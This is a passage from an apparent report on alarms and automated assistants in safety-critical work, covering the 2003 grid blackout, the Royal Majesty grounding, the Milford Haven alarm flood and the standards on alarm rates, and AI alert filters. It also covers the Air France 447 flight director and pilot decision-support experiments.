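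By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped, and the model again did not match the grid. An engineer identified the likely cause, but at 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service. MISO learned that the line was out only when it phoned PJM about 20 minutes later. The contingency analysis did not succeed until 15:41, the minute Star–South Canton tripped for the last time. Both programs were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

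MISO's staff responded differently to the two gaps. For about an hour and a half the programs did not run, and nobody looked into it. When the state estimator was running again but could not reach a solution, the engineers knew they had no valid analysis and started looking for the reason. The failed solution served as a no-recommendation signal for them, but the signal did not reach FirstEnergy, whose operators heard nothing from MISO until 15:36.

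MISO's computers received the breaker changes from FirstEnergy's lines, but the alarms identified only the breakers, so operators had to look up which line each one belonged to. They did not notice the Harding–Chamberlin trip until that evening.

### How much of the blackout was due to the alarm failure

The Task Force divided the causes into four groups. The first was a failure by FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage problems. The second was FirstEnergy's poor awareness of the state of its own grid, which included the alarm failure and the lack of backup monitoring tools and of procedures for testing repairs. The third was overgrown trees, and the fourth was inadequate support from the regional coordinators.

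The three lines tripped because they touched trees. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load when this happened. Working alarms would not have prevented the trips, but they would have alerted the operators to the first one immediately. Just before that trip, the grid could have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Afterwards this was no longer true, and industry rules required the operators to make the grid secure again within 30 minutes.

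The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. With working alarms, FirstEnergy would have had an hour to do this. The alarm failure took away most of that time, but it is less clear that the company would have acted if it had known. It had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers in this situation, did not routinely run a contingency analysis, and had never trained its operators on a simulator for emergencies. Even after 15:45, when the operators knew that the grid was in trouble, they disconnected nobody, though by then it may already have been too late.

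### A navigation system that gave notice

If the alarm program had reported its failure, someone would still have had to notice the report. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995, a failure notice reached no one. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

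According to the NTSB, the GPS unit had signalled the change in four ways. It chirped like a wristwatch for less than a second, and kept two abbreviations on its own screen, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL". It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that an installer could have connected to a louder alarm. But the autopilot was not programmed to check for the invalid mark, and the NTSB found that the central console, where the officers worked, switched to the estimated positions without any visible change.

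The GPS unit's designers had not foreseen this arrangement. According to the NTSB, they built it in the 1980s as a stand-alone device, when dead reckoning was still common, and the automatic switch to dead reckoning was meant to keep it useful if the satellite signal failed. On the Royal Majesty, the unit was part of a larger system, and it hid the fault by continuing to supply positions. It stayed in dead-reckoning mode, unlike the guidance on Air France 447, which came and went.

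The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* describes a second misleading silence, from the shallow-water alarm, which the crew had left set to a depth of zero. At the usual three metres, it would have sounded over two shoals on the ship's path.

### A monitor for the alarm program

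Bainbridge proposed "alarms on alarms" in 1983. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, now requires them. Its standard *TOP-010-1* requires every company that operates transmission lines or balances supply and demand to have an alarm process monitor, which notifies the company's operators when the alarm processor fails. A parallel NERC standard requires the same of regional coordinators.

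NERC listed the blackout report among the three reports it considered in drafting these rules. The US federal energy regulator issued its order on the rules on 22 September 2016, thirteen years after the blackout, according to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*.

A revised version of the standard, TOP-010-1(i), keeps the requirement. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical heartbeat design, the alarm program sends a short message every few seconds, and a second program alerts the operators if several messages in a row fail to arrive. At FirstEnergy, such a monitor could have warned the operators within a minute or so of the stall, about 50 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin tripped. It also takes very little of their attention,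 because it alerts them only when the alarm program has failed.

A heartbeat is useful only if it stops when the system stops processing alarms. At 15:08, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed the alarm program running although it was producing no alarms, and a heartbeat sent by another part of the program could have continued too. A more reliable test would feed an artificial event into the system every few minutes and confirm that an alarm reaches the operator's console. NERC allows the alarm system's monitor to be part of the main monitoring system or separate from it. Separate hardware seems safer, because FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program and then also failed.

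A heartbeat monitor detects a process that has stopped, but not a running one that gives poor advice. MISO had a tool that watched selected groups of lines for possible overloads. It ran throughout the afternoon, so a heartbeat monitor would not have raised an alarm. But after 15:05 the tool's model still included Harding–Chamberlin, so it did not predict the overload that would follow if Hanna–Juniper tripped.

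TOP-010-1(i) partly covers this problem through a separate requirement on the quality of analysis. NERC suggests checking whether a calculation reaches a solution and how well that solution matches real-time measurements, and companies must set out how they will show operators the quality of the results. These checks would catch a state estimator that cannot reach a solution, and may catch an outdated model if its errors are large enough to show up in the measurements. They would not catch a poor switching action that an assistant recommends despite accurate data and a valid calculation.

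## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion and the limits set on alarm rates

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994, the control system presented two operators with 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds, which was far more than they could read. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion, and its work led to the limits on alarm rates that process plants use today.

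### A closed valve that the screen showed as open

The trouble began with a thunderstorm that morning, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil, and dips in the power supply disturbed the other units. Staff shut down the distillation unit but tried to keep running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels.

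Flow through the cracking unit fell, and the outlet valve of one of its columns closed automatically to keep the column from running dry. The valve should have reopened when the flow recovered, but it stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by the normal route, so the pressure rose until relief valves released the contents into the flare system, which burns off surplus gas. The operators spent hours dealing with the consequences of the closed valve.

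The released liquid collected in the flare drum, a vessel that catches liquid before the gas reaches the flare. The company had earlier changed how the drum emptied without assessing the consequences, and it could no longer empty fast enough. The drum overfilled, and a corroded outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and the damage cost about £48 million to repair.

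The operators could have found the blockage by comparing how much liquid was entering the column with how much was leaving, but each screen showed only part of the process. The flare drum's high-level alarm also signalled that liquid was building up where it should not, but the operators missed it among the other alarms. The system had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had marked 87% of them as high priority, so the drum's alarm had the same rank as about 1,770 others.

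HSE listed the excessive number of alarms as a failing alongside poor maintenance, the unassessed modification and the decision to keep the unit running. A shorter alarm list would have given the operators a better chance of realising that they needed to shut the unit down, although it would not have opened the valve.

### How one fault produces a flood

The measurements in a plant depend on each other. When a valve sticks shut and blocks a column's outlet, the column's liquid level rises past its high limit and then its very high limit, and its pressure does the same. The next column gets no feed, so its flow and level drop below their low limits, and a pump with no liquid reaching it may trip. Each of these events has its own alarm, because engineers usually set alarms one measurement at a time and for normal operation. If the blockage pushes ten measurements past two limits each, the stuck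 valve sets off 20 alarms.

Repeating alarms can greatly increase the total. If a level alarm sounds at 80% and the reading wavers between 79.9% and 80.1%, each rise past 80% counts as a new alarm. Three readings that each do this every ten seconds produce 180 alarms in ten minutes, nine times as many as the fault itself. A major incident at a nuclear power station may produce 50 to 300 alarms a minute, according to research reviewed by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*.

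Computers made floods of alarms more likely. Until the 1970s, each alarm needed its own light on a wall panel and its own wiring, so engineers had to justify each one, as ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) explains. On a modern control system, engineers can add an alarm with a click, and many plants use alarms to announce ordinary events such as a pump stopping.

In an alarm flood, the first alarm is often the most informative, but later ones soon push it off a scrolling list. The remaining alarms can seem to contradict each other. For example, if one column is too full and the next is too empty, these look like two separate faults when the valve between them appears to be open. The horn sounds for every new alarm until somebody acknowledges it, and pressing the button is much quicker than reading the message. Stanton and colleagues cite evidence that operators tend to acknowledge repeating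 alarms before finding their source. On some panels an acknowledged alarm then looks like the other active alarms, so the operator can no longer tell which came last.

### The limits

After the explosion, HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the others and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. A later HSE research report found that the problems at the Texaco refinery were widespread in industry, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

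The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published numerical limits in 1999, in a guide known as EEMUA 191. It recommends an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Two formal standards use similar figures. ISA-18.2 (*Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, 2016 edition) allows an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes, and IEC 62682 (*Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, 2022 edition) treats about one as acceptable. Both keep the limit of ten after an upset. ABB points out that a company can comply with IEC 62682 but not with EEMUA 191, because EEMUA 191 is guidance and contains no mandatory requirements.

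Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) lists EEMUA's ratings for different alarm rates. EEMUA's scale had no rating for average rates of 2 to 5, or for rates of 10 to 20 after an upset, so Reising and Montgomery added their own.

| Alarms per 10 minutes | As a long-run average | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
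| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive; operators very likely to stop using the system |

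Milford Haven's rate was equivalent to 257 alarms in ten minutes, or about 129 for each operator.

The standards also define alarm floods numerically. In guidance from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. The lower threshold for the end prevents one long flood from counting as several short ones when the rate briefly dips to nine. The usual target is to spend less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven hours a month. The control-system maker Emerson lists 5% as the level at which a plant should act.

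The recommended split of alarm priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. ABB adds a top priority level for fewer than 1% of alarms. If Milford Haven had followed this pattern, about 100 of its alarms would have been high priority.

### Time needed and time available

Reising and Montgomery describe an earlier study that used video recordings of operators responding to upsets in a realistic simulator. From the frequency and duration of each kind of response, the researchers estimated that an operator takes about 49 seconds to deal with one alarm. At that speed, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have needed 3 hours and 45 minutes of work. Two operators had 10.7 minutes each, or 21.4 minutes in total, so they could have dealt with 26 alarms and would have had to ignore the other 249.

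The operators would have chosen which 26 alarms to deal with largely by priority. If about 5% of the 275 alarms had been high priority, the operators could have handled all 14 or so in the time available. But if 87% were high priority, as in the system as a whole, there were about 239, and the label was almost no help in choosing.

The same figure fits the limit for upsets quite well. Ten alarms at 49 seconds each take just over eight minutes, or 82% of a ten-minute period, and research on mental workload suggests that people should not be busy more than about 80% of the time.

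### What the limits rest on

Much of the evidence on EEMUA's limits came after it had published them. In 2005 Reising and Montgomery checked whether plants could meet the limits, using records from 37 operator consoles, mainly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third of the consoles met the limit for the average rate, and another quarter were in the manageable range. The mean was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about 5 in an earlier HSE survey. But the companies found it easier to supply data from their better consoles, so the figures for the whole industry were probably worse.

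Hardly any of the 37 consoles came near the peak limit, which applies during upsets. Two never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, but they may not have had a serious upset during the study. Twenty-four exceeded 100 in ten minutes at least once. Reising and Montgomery concluded that the average limit is achievable and that the peak limit was a challenge for the technology of the time.

Researchers at Louisiana State University used a pipeline simulator to test whether operators perform worse above the limits, first with students. The students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, and more slowly at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) calls the drop between 10 and 20 severe, and a 2015 journal version recommends at most one alarm per minute.

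Professional refinery and pipeline operators did better. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, and took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At the highest rate, this meant almost 13 minutes of work every ten minutes, and a queue built up. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

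These results make ten alarms in ten minutes look cautious for an experienced operator who does nothing else. But during a real upset, operators also have to adjust the plant and talk to colleagues. The magazine Chemical Engineering warns that operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only when the alarms are simple. The exact limit is debatable, but the alarm rate at Milford Haven was above any plausible one. Even at 19 seconds per alarm, the two operators there could have dealt with only 67 of the 275 alarms.

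Stanton and colleagues examined whether the rate of alarms or the share of important ones matters more. Forty-five volunteers sorted messages into target alarms and others while also doing a second task. They did worse with one message per second than with one every four or eight seconds. Changing the share of targets between 2%, 6% and 10% made no significant difference. Each group had only five people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It was also too short for volunteers to get into the habit of ignoring alarms.

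### Reducing the flood

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that require no action. IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that operators should have time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. Many alarms do not meet these criteria. In a 1983 study that Stanton and colleagues cite, only 7% of alarms led operators to do anything. ABB reports that a review to remove alarms requiring no action at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. ABB sells such reviews and offers no comparison with a similar plant that did not have one.

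A deadband keeps an alarm from repeating when a reading wavers around its threshold. If the alarm is set at 80% with a deadband of two points, it cannot go off again until the level has dropped below 78%.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that are expected in the current situation. For example, when operators have stopped a pump on purpose, they don't need an alarm for low flow behind it. Grouping by cause replaces the separate alarms from one fault with a single message, such as "outlet blocked", with the details underneath. Both methods need correct information about the plant. At Milford Haven, a program that relied on the indicated valve position would have ruled out the actual cause.

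Showing operators fewer alarms does not always improve their decisions. Stanton and colleagues review an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita (1989) in which a new display with colour coding hid 80% of the alarms. Operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than with the old display. Another study found no improvement from a system that used logic to reduce the number of alarms. Stanton and colleagues suggest that seemingly redundant alarms help operators follow how a disturbance develops, and that operators have to search for this information when the system hides it. They recommend defining alarms better and improving how displays present them. The Louisiana students responded faster at 20 alarms per ten minutes when the display grouped alarms by priority. The professionals gained less from the grouping, although 80% of them preferred it.

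Engineers can also use machine learning to group alarms. They collect past or simulated alarm floods, label each with its cause and train a classifier on the order in which the alarms arrived. When a new flood begins, the classifier compares its first alarms with the known patterns and identifies the most likely cause, ideally within a minute or two. The latest edition of EEMUA's guide *Alarm Systems* (2024) has an appendix on fault detection with pattern recognition and neural networks.

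Serious alarm floods are rare, so a classifier has few real examples to learn from, and the next accident may have a cause that those examples don't include. A program that must always choose from its list of known causes will then name a wrong one, when the operator has no time to check it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis even when they faced only one fault. A flood classifier therefore needs to be able to abstain and tell the operator that the pattern is unfamiliar.

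### An AI that decides which alarms to show

Cyber-defence teams are similarly overloaded with alerts, and some now use AI to investigate them before a person sees them. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false, according to a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite these figures in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, which proposes an AI filter for submarines. On a submarine, one technician would monitor a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to run the combat system. Signs of a real intrusion would appear in the same list as alerts about outdated printer software.

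Their filter would estimate how busy the technician is from data the submarine already records. It would assume a high load if, for example, a torpedo is in the water, more than 15 vessels are nearby or the submarine has manoeuvred three times in an hour. It would also estimate exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active. The AI would handle and log more low-value alerts by itself when the technician is busier, and show the technician more alerts when exposure is higher. With the alerts it shows, it would present either the riskiest step of its reasoning or all of it. When communications allow, it could pass a difficult case to specialists on shore.

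Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that these estimates predict how well people review alerts, but nobody has tested this yet. They also warn that an attacker could influence the volume of alerts, yet they use that volume as an input when estimating the technician's capacity. An attacker who generated many harmless alerts might then cause the filter to show fewer of them.

Operators can over-rely on the filter itself, even when it works as intended. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that when the AI handles more alerts during busy periods, operators may learn to approve its decisions without checking. Complacency is also strongest when people have several tasks, which is when this filter would handle the most alerts. A quiet display may also mean that the AI saw an alert and wrongly dismissed it, an error the operator cannot correct by reading the display more carefully.

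If 17% of the survey's 4,484 daily alerts are true, there are about 762 true alerts a day. A team that deals with a third of all alerts, chosen at random, misses about 510 of the true ones. Suppose a filter hides 90% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones. The team then sees about 1,120 alerts, two-thirds of them true, and has time for all of them. It misses only the 15 true alerts that the filter hid, but these are among about 3,365 hidden alerts that nobody has a reason to open.

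Conklin and colleagues require the system to keep every hidden alert for later audit and people to review a sample regularly. In this example, a daily sample of 50 hidden alerts would contain a true one about every four or five days. If the filter got worse and hid 20% of true alerts, the sample would contain about two a day, and the team would soon notice the change. But at five minutes per alert, the reviews take more than four hours a day, and they work only if the reviewer recognises a true alert that the AI has already labelled harmless.

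Direct evidence on how people use such systems is limited. Conklin and colleagues found only one long-term study of analysts using language models in a working security centre, by Singh and colleagues (2025). The analysts used the models mainly to understand alerts and gather context, and seldom for the final decision. Singh and colleagues say the models should present evidence instead of recommendations. For process plants, the formaldehyde experiment by Amazu and colleagues filtered alarms for some operators but did not test what they do when a filter hides an alarm that matters.

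### Months of false alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors cause a different problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, and in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. At 350 alarms per bed, a nurse looking after two beds would get about five alarms every ten minutes. That is about half the rate at which an alarm flood begins, but as a long-run average in a plant it would count as possibly over-demanding.

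At these rates, between 2 and 52 of the 350 daily alarms at a bed would be valid. Because so few are valid, nurses learn over months to expect a false alarm, and studies have found that they respond more slowly to real events. In 2011 the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked alarms as the top health-technology hazard. The experiment by Stanton and colleagues, in which the share of important alarms made no difference, was too short to capture this effect.

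To solve the problem, a hospital has to remove false alarms, not just limit the alarm rate. If it halved the rate by discarding every second alarm, the same share of the remaining alarms would be false. It could instead adjust the alarm thresholds to each patient, or wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm so that a reading disturbed by movement can recover, though the wait would also delay true alarms.

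## Air France 447 and the guidance that vanished and returned

On Air France flight 447, a true alarm sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. For most of that time, guidance on their displays favoured keeping the nose up, although they needed to lower it.

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals most likely blocked its airspeed probes. Less than four and a half minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, recovered the flight recorders almost two years after the crash. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs what the crew saw and heard.

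### Two bars that show where to steer

The flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display. The vertical bar shows which way to roll the aircraft, and the horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path its computers have calculated. If the autopilot is off, the pilot flies by hand and can choose whether to follow the bars. The flight director is therefore an assistant as this report uses the term, and it is the kind that recommends a specific action.

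Pilots have good reason to trust the flight director, since they fly most of every flight with its bars on. Under the operating instructions, automatic systems are aids, but pilots should switch the bars off if they don't intend to follow them.

The computers need valid data from at least two of the three air data sources, which measure speed and altitude, to calculate the guidance. Without this data, the bars vanish and a red flag replaces them. This is an abstention with a no-recommendation signal. However, the flight director stays on and its button stays lit. Once enough sources have been valid again for about a second, the flag disappears and the bars return by themselves. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control also turn off when the data are bad, but they stay off until a pilot presses a button.

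### From the lost airspeeds to the sea

The captain was resting, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying. The table combines the BEA's reconstruction of the bars with its record of the stall warning, which sounds when the aircraft is close to losing lift.

| Time | Guidance bars | Stall warning | Aircraft and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Guide to the cruise altitude | Silent | Autopilot disconnects; the co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
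| 2:10:08 | Vanish | Two bursts of a second or less | Aircraft starts to climb steeply |
| 2:10:17 | Return for 4 seconds | Silent | Co-pilots say that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:26 | Return for 10 seconds, aiming for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute | Silent | The second co-pilot asks the first to descend |
| 2:10:42 | Return for 1 second, aiming for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute | Silent | Climb continues |
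| 2:10:47 | Return for 53 seconds with the same aim | Starts at 2:10:51 | Full thrust, nose up; aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and stalls |
| 2:11:40 | Vanish | Stops at about 2:11:45 | Captain returns; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 | Return for 6 seconds, still aiming for a climb | Sounds again | Nose-up input |
| 2:13:57 | Return for about a second | Sounds again | Nose-up input |
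| 2:14:28 | | | Aircraft hits the sea |

The loss of airspeed readings also set off a small alarm flood. Messages about the consequences replaced one another on a screen with room for seven lines. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the crew got no message about it. The messages included a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the crew fear flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning.

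The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the flight directors and set a fixed nose angle and thrust. Neither co-pilot called for it. The BEA studied 13 similar incidents and found no sign in the recorded data that any crew had followed the procedure or switched off the flight directors.

### What the bars indicated, and whether the pilot followed them

The bars had been guiding the pilot to the cruise altitude, but when they came back at 2:10:26 they guided him to climb at 6,000 feet per minute. The aircraft had been climbing at that rate three seconds earlier, so the computers had apparently adopted it as the target. However, the aircraft was climbing only because the pilot had pulled too hard on the stick. The display's mode labels showed the change, but neither co-pilot read them out.

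The bars indicated "nose up" only part of the time. During those ten seconds the horizontal bar first moved down, which agreed with what the pilot was doing, and then up, while his colleague wanted him to descend. When the bars returned at 2:10:47, they indicated a slightly higher nose. An aircraft that is losing speed can hold a climb rate only by raising its nose further, which slows it more.

The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the flight director bars during the long stall warning. It calculated where the bars would have been and found that he held the nose close to the indicated position, on average slightly above it. But elsewhere it writes that it is not sure the crew followed the bars, or even noticed them disappearing and reappearing. In the trade press, AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) has a less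 cautious title.

The caution seems right. The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, and the BEA could calculate it only approximately for some periods. The pilot may also have raised the nose for other reasons, such as thinking the aircraft was flying too fast or remembering the 12.5-degree nose angle from the stall procedure for take-off. The bars also explain little of the initial climb, because they disappeared three seconds after the autopilot disconnected and did not return for another nine seconds.

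In most of the 13 similar incidents, the bars vanished and came back each time, and those crews kept control, so returning guidance is not enough on its own to cause an accident. The BEA lists the bars as one possible reason the crew did not act on the stall warning, along with poor training for high-altitude flying and earlier bursts of the warning that could have seemed false.

### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

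A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does with the stick, but when they lose the airspeed readings, this protection ends and only the stall warning remains.

The stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. This rule is meant to prevent false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly. Its designers evidently did not allow for an aircraft falling at an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At that angle the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall.

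About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the measured speeds rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice after that, he seems to have responded to the warning by pulling the nose up, and the warning then stopped. A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising the nose ended it.

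The stall warning sounded when the computers detected a stall, and was silent both when they detected none and when they could not determine whether there was one. The blank panel in the grid control room is ambiguous in the same way. Unlike the grid operator's actions, though, the pilots' actions on Air France 447 made the signal come and go, so each attempt to test the situation produced misleading evidence.

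This probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA believes that by then only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered the aircraft. But the on-and-off warning also confused the captain, who had returned to the cockpit just before it first stopped and had to work out what was wrong from what he could see and hear.

### Giving notice without adding to the flood

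A red flag appeared when the flight director withdrew its guidance, but it was easy to miss among many other signals. Only the mode labels marked the return of the bars, even though the guidance now had a different aim.

The BEA argues that the bars were more believable when they came back because they had vanished earlier, which implied that the guidance was valid whenever they were present. Any assistant that abstains similarly gives the operator a reason to trust its later advice, but that trust is justified only if the test for abstaining covers the ways the advice can be wrong. The flight director's test covered only its input data, and did so imperfectly. In two of the 13 incidents, crews switched the autopilot back on when two airspeeds agreed but were both wrong. After 2:10:47 on Air France 447, two airspeeds were correct, but the guidance was still harmful because it aimed for a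 climb.

A better design would work as the autopilot already did, withdrawing the guidance once, with a clear notice, and keeping it off until the pilot asks for it. Announcing every change would have been a poor solution because the bars vanished seven times and returned six times in under four minutes, which would have added 13 signals to an alarm flood.

It would be dangerous for a warning to stay off until someone switched it back on. If its input becomes invalid, the warning could keep sounding until valid readings show that the danger has passed, but this risks a long false alarm. It could instead change to a distinct message that it can no longer measure the danger. This adds a signal, but it would have told the captain that the silence did not mean the stall was over.

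### What the BEA recommended and what changed

In July 2012 the BEA made five recommendations on these displays and warnings to EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. In two of them, it recommended that EASA require reviews of the flight director. One review would cover when the bars may return and whether a pilot should have to switch them back on. The other would cover the flight director's logic, so that the bars either disappear or show appropriate guidance when the stall warning sounds.

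The BEA also recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and asked EASA to determine when a dedicated visual signal should accompany the sound. Its fifth recommendation was that EASA study a dedicated message for cases where the computers have detected the underlying fault. The BEA had already asked for flight recorders to store the position of the bars.

By then, regulators and companies had mainly changed the probes and the training. EASA restricted the type of probe fitted to the aircraft, and Air France replaced its probes. Airbus recommended simulator sessions on flying by hand at high altitude, and Air France added sessions on unreliable airspeed. The BEA's list of changes up to July 2012 includes no changes to the logic of the flight director or the stall warning.

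An earlier measure did address the return of automation: in December 2010 EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. A similar delay for the bars on Air France 447 would have prevented the five of their six returns that lasted ten seconds or less. The longest return would still have begun at about 2:11:17, during the stall warning, and the bars would still have guided the pilots to climb. Preventing it would have required a check against the stall warning.

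### Helping pilots before they need a recommendation

Even a flight director with better logic gives a finished instruction and leaves the pilot to work out whether it makes sense. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that instead supports the pilot's own reasoning, starting before an emergency. They studied decisions about diverting to another airport, which take minutes, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had seconds.

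Thirty-two professional pilots each flew three scenarios alone in a simulator, with one of four versions of an assistant on a tablet. All versions had a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. In two versions, the assistant recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. In two, it also worked during normal flight, highlighting possible problems such as a wet runway. The researchers call this continuous support.

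In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed an hour before the flight was due to land. The assistant favoured Hanover, which looked good in the table but was filling up with other diverted flights. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only the information in the table, which did not include traffic. They counted choosing Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliance.

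| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency begins | Over-reliant choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Table and map only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Not available | Recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted problems | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | Highlighted problems | Recommended airports | 3 of 8 |

Only the version with recommendations alone differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The results suggest, but don't establish, that continuous support makes recommendations safer. By the same test, a gap as large as that between 6 of 8 and 3 of 8 would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

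The assistant also influenced pilots when it gave no recommendations. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots considered the wetness harmless but found the red hard to ignore.

Pilots given only recommendations did not decide faster than those given continuous support. In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and almost everyone chose Casablanca. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Many pilots with the combined version had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight and needed the recommendation only as confirmation, while those seeing it for the first time had to check it from scratch.

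In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was the quick overview of information. Seventeen wanted to know what the assistant had taken into account, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach. Far fewer asked how it reached its recommendations. In a chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, alerts without a suggested move improved later play, which also supports helping people reason for themselves.

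Continuous support helped less when the emergency interrupted the pilot's planning. In the first scenario, pilots spent several minutes securing a failed engine before choosing an airport. By then the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess their options. An assistant that withdraws its advice without warning would cause a similar interruption, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their assistant never withdrew a recommendation partway through a decision or brought one back with a different aim.

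## Breast screening and what readers infer when the AI marks nothing

Radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, and only about 6 in every 1,000 women they screen turn out to have cancer. Software can help by marking suspicious areas, but it leaves some cancers unmarked. Several experiments suggest that readers treat the absence of a mark as stronger evidence against cancer than it is.

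### Reading a screening mammogram

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes breast screening in Germany. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

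A reader's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom they don't recall. Even two readers miss many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the others become interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round.

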